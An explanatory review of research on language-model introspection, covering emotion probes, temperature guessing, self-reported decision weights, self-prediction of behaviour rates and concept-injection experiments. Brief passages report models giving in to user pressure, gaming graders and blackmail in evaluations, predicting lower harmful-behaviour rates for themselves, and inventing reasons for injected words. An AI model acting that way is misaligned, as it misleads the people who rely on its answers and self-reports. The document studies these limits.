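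A probe may also pick up the subject matter. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they found by having a model write stories without naming the emotion. Their example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that such a story is full of words that often appear near "desperate". The paper tested static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually surround it. Averages of these vectors reproduced the evidence that emotions can be decoded from such stories, although static vectors contain no information about a model's state.

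That test recreated the procedure on new stories because the original ones are not public. It also addresses only the decoding. The Anthropic team had also found that its directions influence what Claude writes, which a list of word associations can't explain. But as Martorell and Bianchi mention, the same team found that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text. A high sadness score could reflect the user's sadness, which is another reason LaMDA's "variables" wouldn't have shown that LaMDA felt anything.

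These doubts make it unclear what the models' ratings failed to match. The doubts do less to explain why the same probes matched the ratings much better after the question than before it.

### Ratings from a much larger model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes a similar comparison for a far more capable model. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, using 41 opening questions and conducting around 40 interviews for each. On the questions about possibly negative aspects of its situation, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment at an average of 4.51 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above neutral.

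The researchers compared these ratings with 57 emotion probes. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, including 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". These are about as strong as the average link that Martorell and Bianchi found after the question, but picking the best of 57 probes tends to exaggerate a result.

Anthropic read the probes at the start of the turn in which Mythos 5 gave its rating. The smaller models' ratings also matched the probe readings best at that point, so the comparison can't show whether the rating reflects the model's state earlier in the interview. A probe reading from the previous turn would help test this.

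The wording of the questions also affected both measurements. The emotion probes gave more positive readings when the prompt said the interview came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The self-ratings differed by 0.85 points between interviewers who led the model in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one. Anthropic warns that its probes respond to surface meaning and context, and interprets the results cautiously.

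Unlike LaMDA, Mythos 5 expressed doubts about its own reports. In 99 percent of responses it said it couldn't verify whether its introspection had any access to its underlying computation, and it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against its internal states. Anthropic suggests that these doubts may arise simply because the training text contains more discussion of the problem than it used to, and doesn't think they come from advanced self-awareness.

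## Temperature, probabilities, decision weights and error rates

Nobody knows exactly what a happiness probe measures, so it is hard to interpret a rating that doesn't match one. This problem doesn't arise for quantities whose true value researchers can set or measure directly, such as a model's sampling temperature, the probabilities it assigns to words, the weight it gives each consideration in a decision, and how often it behaves in a certain way.

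### A setting that the forward pass never uses

At the end of a forward pass, every token in the vocabulary has a score. The program running the model divides these scores by a number called the temperature, $T$, and converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 67 percent. At 0.5 this rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it falls to 51 percent, so the program picks the other two more often. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026).

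For a given text, the forward pass runs identically and produces the same scores at every temperature. The temperature affects later passes only through the tokens the program picks. Unless the prompt states the temperature, a model can only infer it from the text it has written.

Users of many recent models can't choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 of 205 models as offering no control over it, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

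### Guessing the temperature from a sentence about elephants

Comsa and Shanahan chose temperature for *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* because people have nothing like it, so a model can't report its own temperature by copying human self-reports. They contrast this with describing a creative process, where copying is easy. After writing a poem about elephants, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which they attribute to mimicry.

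When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having one, and it sometimes confused the term with body temperature. It did better when asked to write a short sentence about elephants first and judge the temperature from that. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

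Comsa and Shanahan count these two answers as introspection under their lightweight definition because the temperature affected the sentence, the sentence affected the verdict, and the verdict was correct. They offer the answers as examples of this concept and acknowledge that the model was not always right.

Song and colleagues measured how often such verdicts are right, using two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models. They kept the request but varied the sentence it asked for, which could be "factual", "crazy" or unspecified, and about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each version three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

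The researchers then tested for privileged access. They took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had all four models judge which temperature had been used for each one. The judges also saw what kind of sentence the prompt had requested. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and accuracy was no better than chance.

The first experiment would lead us to expect chance accuracy. The prompts asked for crazy sentences at both low and high temperatures, so a model that always answers "HIGH" after a crazy sentence will be right about half the time. The result is strong evidence that the verdicts follow the requested style, but weaker evidence about whether models have an advantage over outsiders. Aoki and colleagues summarise it as showing that another model can infer the temperature equally well, but neither model could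 infer it here.

Long passages from neutral prompts would be a better test, because a high temperature would have more chances to produce odd words. In principle, a model could even have an advantage with its own text, since the passes that produced it also computed how unlikely each chosen word was. Neither experiment gives any evidence that models use this information.

### Grammar judgments and the probabilities behind them

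Unlike the temperature, token probabilities come directly from the forward pass, so they might seem easier for a model to report. Song, Mahowald and Hu, three of the four researchers who ran the temperature study, had already tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one feature that made one grammatical and the other ungrammatical.

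They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure asks the model, for example, which is the better English sentence, and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Models can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked with the sentences in both orders, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and averaged:

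$$\Delta_{\text{stated}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, so they would often agree even if their errors were unrelated. If each were right 90 percent of the time, for example, they would agree on 82 percent of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. On the 294 pairs where the models differed most, the correlation between the two methods never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

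Even a weak link could reflect privileged access if a model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities. But a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so this could happen without introspection. The researchers therefore included near twins, such as copies of an OLMo model trained from different random starting weights. A model's stated judgments predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The advantage in predicting its own was larger than chance only in comparisons with unrelated models, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled statistically for similarity.

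They repeated the comparison with a simpler task, choosing the likelier next word. Two of the four datasets contained only nonsense sentences or random strings of words, with no correct answers, which made a model's own quirks easier to detect. Again, a model's stated judgments weren't reports of its own probabilities. The judgments did carry information about language, and in models with at least 70 billion parameters they were more accurate than the probabilities.

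*Me, Myself, and π* found a more favourable result on other tasks. Models had to predict, for instance, the fifth word of an answer they hadn't written, or what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, they predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, by a statistically significant margin. The paper didn't use near twins to control for similarity between models, though, so part of the advantage may have the same explanation as in the grammar study.

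### Giving Macbeth a taste in condos

It helps if researchers can choose the true values at random, because a model can't then guess them from common sense. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. Every option has five attributes, and each attribute has a random decision weight $w_i$ between −100 and +100. The character picks the option with the higher total

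$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that all five are comparable.

Suppose, leaving aside the other three attributes, that Macbeth has a decision weight of +80 for quiet surroundings and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with 0.5 for quiet and 0.9 for ceiling height scores 40 − 36 = 4. A condo with 0.4 for quiet and 0.2 for ceiling height scores 32 − 8 = 24, so Macbeth chooses the noisier condo with the lower ceilings.

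The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character. None of these 5,000 examples stated a decision weight. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to find the decision weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

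In separate conversations, the models were asked to consider a new pair of options and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Their reports correlated with the measured decision weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the measured values. Correlation also reflects only relative size, so a model that reported every decision weight at half its true value would score the same as one that reported the true values. A reported "80" is therefore better evidence that an attribute matters a lot than that the correct figure is 80.

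Training improved the reports. The researchers gave the models the correct decision weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

### Could an outsider do as well?

One objection is that the researchers estimated the decision weights from the models' choices. Anyone who sees enough of those choices can do the same, so the weights aren't private in the way that hunger is.

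A rough calculation suggests that an outsider could estimate the decision weights from only a few choices. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character. Suppose an outsider instead watches ten choices, subtracts the rejected option's attributes from the chosen option's each time, and adds up the differences. If the attributes vary independently and the model always follows its decision weights, this crude estimate would correlate with the weights at about 0.75, which is as good as the reports after training. Real choices are less consistent, but the self-reports have no clear advantage under the limit on computation in Song and colleagues' definition of introspection.

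The objection shows that outsiders could also get the information, but not that the models got it by observing their own choices. Each report came from a separate conversation with no earlier choices in it, so the information must have come from changes that fine-tuning made to the model.

How the model used that information is less clear. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices might also have taught the model to state the matching numbers without introspecting. Singh and colleagues note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring at the time of the decision. Lindsey is more optimistic, and points to a related experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking using only a steering pattern. The model was still aware of its tendency, and Lindsey thinks this suggests that such awareness is at least partly introspective.

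### Two models with the same habits and different self-knowledge

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models to see whether reports and choices share a cause. They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models, training small sets of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They never trained the models on self-reports.

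The model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose accurately long before it learned to report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the random preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices.

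The researchers then removed the added weights layer by layer. The later version of the 32-billion-parameter model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. A test on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. Its reports were poor when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

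They also created 32 pairs of models trained on the same new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others.

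This is good evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, because they depended on some of the same components as the choices. At 1,000 steps, the model made sensible, consistent choices but gave mostly wrong reasons for them, so good behaviour doesn't show that a self-description is accurate. The setting is narrow. The models that reported accurately were also all built on the version with more training, so other effects of that training may have contributed to the difference.

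### Predicting how often a model gives in

People often want to know something broader than how a model weighs ceiling heights, such as how often it makes mistakes or gives in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such rates. They used nine evaluations, on topics including knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, gaming a grading scheme, misuse of tools and blackmail. They tested nine models and ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning, which gave twelve entries.

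In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user then insists on a different answer. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each school subject. They also described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would give in. Llama 3.3 predicted 0 for every subject, although its measured rates varied.

For each model and evaluation, they correlated predicted rates with measured rates across situations, then averaged the results. A model could therefore score well by identifying the situations where it gives in most, even if all its predicted rates were too low.

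| Information given | Who or what the answer is about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates | The model, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
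| The exact test items | "Capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Each of the other models, answering about itself | +0.35 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. Showing a model the exact test items raised its score to +0.24. When the researchers used the same items but asked about capable AI agents in general instead of "you", the score was +0.28. The difference is not statistically significant, so the +0.24 does not by itself show self-knowledge.

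### Why replace "you" with AI agents in general?

A model may correctly predict that it gives in more often on law than on arithmetic just by knowing that most models do, much as nearly anyone can correctly say "I have two kidneys." Replacing "you" in the question with another subject removes the reference to the model but keeps the general information. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model's supposed self-knowledge wasn't contributing to it.

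This reasoning has a gap, because a model might answer questions about AI agents by using itself as the example. If so, its answers should fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The average correlation was only slightly higher with a model's own behaviour (+0.27) than with that of other models (+0.25). Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

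The control is only informative where models differ. The researchers estimated how much of a model's behaviour was specific to it with

$$\text{specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. On the knowledge test the share was only about 0.04, since models find the same subjects hard, so there was almost nothing personal to know. It reached about 0.97 on tests in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. The models saw only the opening of those long interactions, however, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

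The demographic bias test, which asks for single yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole, may be the fairest case. Models differ a lot on it, and its items fully described the situation. The questions about "you" and the questions about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

Blandfort and Pawar found that self-prediction, with the test items shown, made a small contribution (+0.12) beyond what other models' behaviour could predict. This contribution might include some self-knowledge, but it would also include any general insight into the items that the other models' behaviour did not reflect.

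The word "you" clearly affected the predictions. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the test items. On the knowledge test, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that a developer worried about a harmful behaviour should ask about AI agents in general. Bigger models didn't clearly do better, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

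### What fine-tuning on a model's own record changed

A company could measure a model's behaviour and train the model on the results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using records of how readily each one says yes. The correlation between Llama 3.3's predictions of this tendency and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 after training.

But the training also changed the models' behaviour, Llama's most of all, so the record Llama had learned from was partly out of date. On the demographic bias test, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22, while the correlation for predictions based only on other models' behaviour rose by 0.13. More than half of Llama's apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from its behaviour becoming more like that of the other models.

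The gains were also narrow. In another run, the researchers trained models on 30,000 questions about their next response, such as what its second word would be. Llama's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 46 to 74 percent, but its reports of how it generally behaves barely improved (from +0.18 to +0.19).

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation as a hypothesis. The start of a response depends on activations that already exist when the model processes the prompt, so training only has to connect them to an answer. A rate over hundreds of situations doesn't exist in any single forward pass, so training can at best teach the model the rate as a fact, like the population of a city. This would also help explain the better results with decision weights, because Macbeth's ceiling preferences have to affect the computation every time the model chooses a condo for him.

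The decision-weight study reported one broader gain that should be tested with the same control. After learning to report the random preferences, GPT-4o also reported its ordinary assumptions about new characters more accurately, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These preferences weren't random, so the models could have used common sense for both the choices and the reports. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this is why most of their Qwen3 models reported untrained preferences better than chance. Researchers could check whether GPT-4o's reports predict GPT-4o-mini's choices as well as they predict GPT-4o's own choices. If they do, the training may mainly have taught the model to express common sense as numbers.

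## Noticing a concept planted in the activations

Macbeth's condo preferences were lasting, because training had put them into the model's weights. Concept injection tests whether a model can report a temporary change in its activations. Researchers add the pattern for a known concept to the activations during a conversation, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they know exactly what they added and where, they can check the model's answer.

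### Adding "bread" to the stream

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the stream at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of the same recordings for many other words. The resulting list of numbers $v$ is called the concept vector.

During the test, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the stream at the chosen layer and token, $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, and $h'$ is what the later layers receive. If the stream had only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (0.5, -1)$ and $\alpha = 2$ would give $h' = (3, -1)$. The weights and the text stay the same.

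The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply.

Naming the concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread whatever the question. The vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so to say "yes" only when a concept has been injected, the model has to compute something about whether its activations fit the rest of the conversation. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

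### Success in about one trial in five

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words on a range of Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models (the versions Anthropic released) never claimed to detect one.

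The 20 percent rate comes from the most favourable setting, and other settings gave lower rates. With zero false claims in 100 trials, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even so, the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random patterns only when they were about four times as strong as the concept vectors, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

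The injection might make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials. The explanation in the prompt mattered much more. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

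### Invented details around a correct answer

In one example, Lindsey injected a vector taken from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that it seemed "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments, probably encouraged by the wording of the prompt. The experiment could confirm only that the model had detected an injection and roughly identified it. In other replies, the model claimed emotional reactions to the injection, which the experiment didn't test.

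A grounded report and an invented description can appear in the same sentence, and a reader can't tell them apart by style. This is a problem for anyone who cites these experiments in support of a model's detailed self-description, because the experiments support only the part that the researchers checked.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model more clearly invented an explanation. He forced it to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to claim it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the forced answer didn't have this effect. So the claim depended on the model's earlier activations, but it was false, because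 Lindsey had chosen the word.

### "Apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others, and ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen alone.

Both models reported injections more often than they named the injected concept. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of trials at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 percent for reporting an injection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. These figures exclude garbled replies, which strong injections often caused. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama had 50.

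Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8 percent) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent.

Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the injected concept and the models' wrong answers. If the models had partly identified the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". The wrong answers tended to be concrete, pleasant and calm words, even when the researchers excluded "apple". They conclude that the models detected that something was unusual without identifying it, then filled in a likely word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human self-reports.

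It is less clear why the models guess "apple". When asked to "name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent, which suggests that it treats the word as a standard example. But Llama gives it a probability of only 0.01 percent and still chose it most often when it guessed wrong. Claude may have a similar habit, since when Lindsey injected nothing, a version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals most often falsely reported "apple" and "elephant".

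Two further experiments support the idea that detecting and naming are separate processes. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the "Ok." with which the model acknowledges the instructions in the original prompt with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. At the layer where this hint helped most, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. In the second, they stopped the injection before the reply began, and correct naming fell sharply. Much of the naming in the original experiment may therefore have been ordinary steering.

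Models that also handle images show a similar gap, with one exception. According to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 percent of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials. Steering alone, without a question about thoughts, produced the name in 8.7 percent. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, which named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone and gave only three false alarms in 972 trials.

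### More likely to say yes to anything

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The result was very different in a much smaller model.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" before the model answered. The strongest injection at the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 points. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3 percent accuracy. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 points on questions unrelated to injection, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.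 The two shifts were almost identical across all the layers and strengths they tried.

The correction also makes the model look more aware than its replies would. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96 points, so a rise of 3.19 would still leave "NO" ahead on average.

Lederman and Mahowald found that their larger models were only slightly biased towards answering "yes" in general, but more so when the question resembled the injection prompt. At one of the better settings, Qwen agreed in 29 percent of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these other claims. That difference is reasonable evidence of detection, but the answers about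 hands also show how easily an injection can produce a false report about an experience.

A better approach is to ask a question where a bias towards "yes" can't affect the answer. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for, say, the first sentence wouldn't help. At the best setting, the model chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also treats this task as a more specific measure than a yes-or-no question.

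The model could also compare the strengths of two injections. When two sentences received injections of strength 3 and 7, it picked the stronger one with up to 83 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Accuracy was lower when the strengths were closer together. Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance at later layers.

So even a model whose "yes" means nothing can carry usable information about a disturbance. But the model was choosing between sentences the researchers had listed. It never had to say how strong an injection was, and picking the stronger of two doesn't require a scale.

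### Altered activations or an odd prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where its activations were altered, so a model that can detect only the unusual state will seem to detect the alteration. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added what they call a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This pushes the model towards the concept through text alone, without directly altering its activations.

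When their only choices were to report an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair share of the injections and giving few false reports in normal trials. But they also classified gaslight trials as injections.

That alone isn't very damaging, because the models had no better answer available for a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it chose "injection" too often. Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-way test but failed the three-way one.

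Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general, and that the experiments don't establish that the models monitor their own activations. They don't conclude that the models lack this ability, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two cases apart.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "introspection". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. Both positions fit the results so far. On either definition, a model that can't distinguish an injection from a strange instruction shouldn't be trusted when it reports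 which one occurred.

### A signal that fades before the answer

The "apple" answers suggest that models don't know what was injected, but *Latent Introspection* found information about the concept in a Qwen model that usually denied noticing anything. The information was there even though the researchers had removed the injection before asking. With the basic prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

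The researchers then applied the model's final output table to the stream at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It shows which words would be most probable if the computation stopped at each layer. After an injection, with some prompts, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers.

To find out whether the signal included the concept itself, they injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list, which they reshuffled between trials. They measured how much the choice $Y$ revealed about the injected concept $X$ with mutual information:

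$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measure is 0 bits if the model's choices have nothing to do with the injected concept, and 3.17 bits if they always identify it. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, measured at layer 62. At that layer, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time when it was injected and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

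Injecting pure noise couldn't produce this pattern. Neither could a tendency to say the concept's name, because the model answered with a number from a shuffled list. But Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. Its data support the objection, since the model's choices carried the most information about the concept under a prompt where it did no better than chance at yes-or-no detection.

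The study also shows that a model's "no" can be as unreliable as its "yes". When the researchers added a document explaining how earlier activations can reach later tokens, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, compared with 0.8 percent without an injection. But the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

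### The parts that produce a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that Gemma3-27B uses to detect an injected concept. They used features from a stand-in network much like the one in the addition study. Some of these features, which they call gates, push the model towards "No" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

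The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to their activity without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. To measure naming separately, they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, so naming mostly uses other components. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion and is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the components directly.

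Detection still depends partly on the concept. In one set of examples, the model noticed "Trees" in 97 percent of trials and "Monuments" in none. "Content-agnostic" therefore means that the signal behind the "yes" doesn't identify the concept that caused it, even though some concepts are easier to notice than others.

The default "No" comes largely from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there had been one. OLMo, an open model, stopped making false reports after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. The same training may also make models report too few of the real injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its rate of false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

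Zou and colleagues studied attention heads instead, using a task they could grade without another model. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or did nothing, and the model had to answer with a label or "none".

| Model | Correct label after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
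| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten labels would be correct 10 percent of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, which hides some failures. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so the results overstate how well the models would do on concepts in general.

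The researchers found that a small set of "gate heads" affects whether the model reports an injection, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the label. When they made the router heads attend to a candidate they had not altered, the models most often reported that candidate's position. This is good evidence that the answer depends on where those heads attend.

Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that has to report which of ten tokens changed needs attention to bring that information to the end of the prompt. In Lindsey's version, the injection continues at the tokens where the model answers, so attention doesn't need to carry the disturbance there.

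### Shiller's replications

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 4, 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats its experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller tested how much of the apparent success could be explained in other ways, and how the results relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. He calls the overall picture "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it.

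Someone who already expected language models to introspect would find these results less damaging, but Shiller argues that nobody should assume current training methods produce introspection. He also says that definitive conclusions are out of reach, because the most plausible candidates are closed models and outsiders can't run these experiments on them.

He therefore thinks researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different, which seems fair. Lindsey's control questions suggest that Claude doesn't share the simple bias of Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't test whether Claude can tell an injection from a strange prompt. Anthropic could run the gaslight test on Claude to find out.

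### No layer numbers, percentages or circuits

If all the favourable results hold up, a model can sometimes notice an unusual pattern in its activations, sometimes name the concept, and sometimes pick out the affected part of the text. None of these abilities is the same as reading off a layer number, a percentage or a circuit.

In these experiments, the researchers know that they injected "bread" at layer 37 with a strength of 4, but a correct answer mentions only bread. When Zou's models answer "6", they are giving a label that the prompt assigned to a token. To answer "layer 40" or "neuron 2,117", a model would have to connect the number to its own components without a list of labels in the prompt.

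One result suggests that models can't tell what kind of change has been made. In some of the *Latent Introspection* prompts, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights. It detected the injections about as well as when they correctly said that they had changed its activations. So a model's report can depend on an injection even when its explanation comes from the user.

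The circuit that Macar and colleagues found gives a possible reason. Many different disturbances suppress the same gates, so a suppressed gate carries little information about which disturbance suppressed it. Information about the layer or the exact strength would have to reach the answer by another route, as the concept sometimes does.

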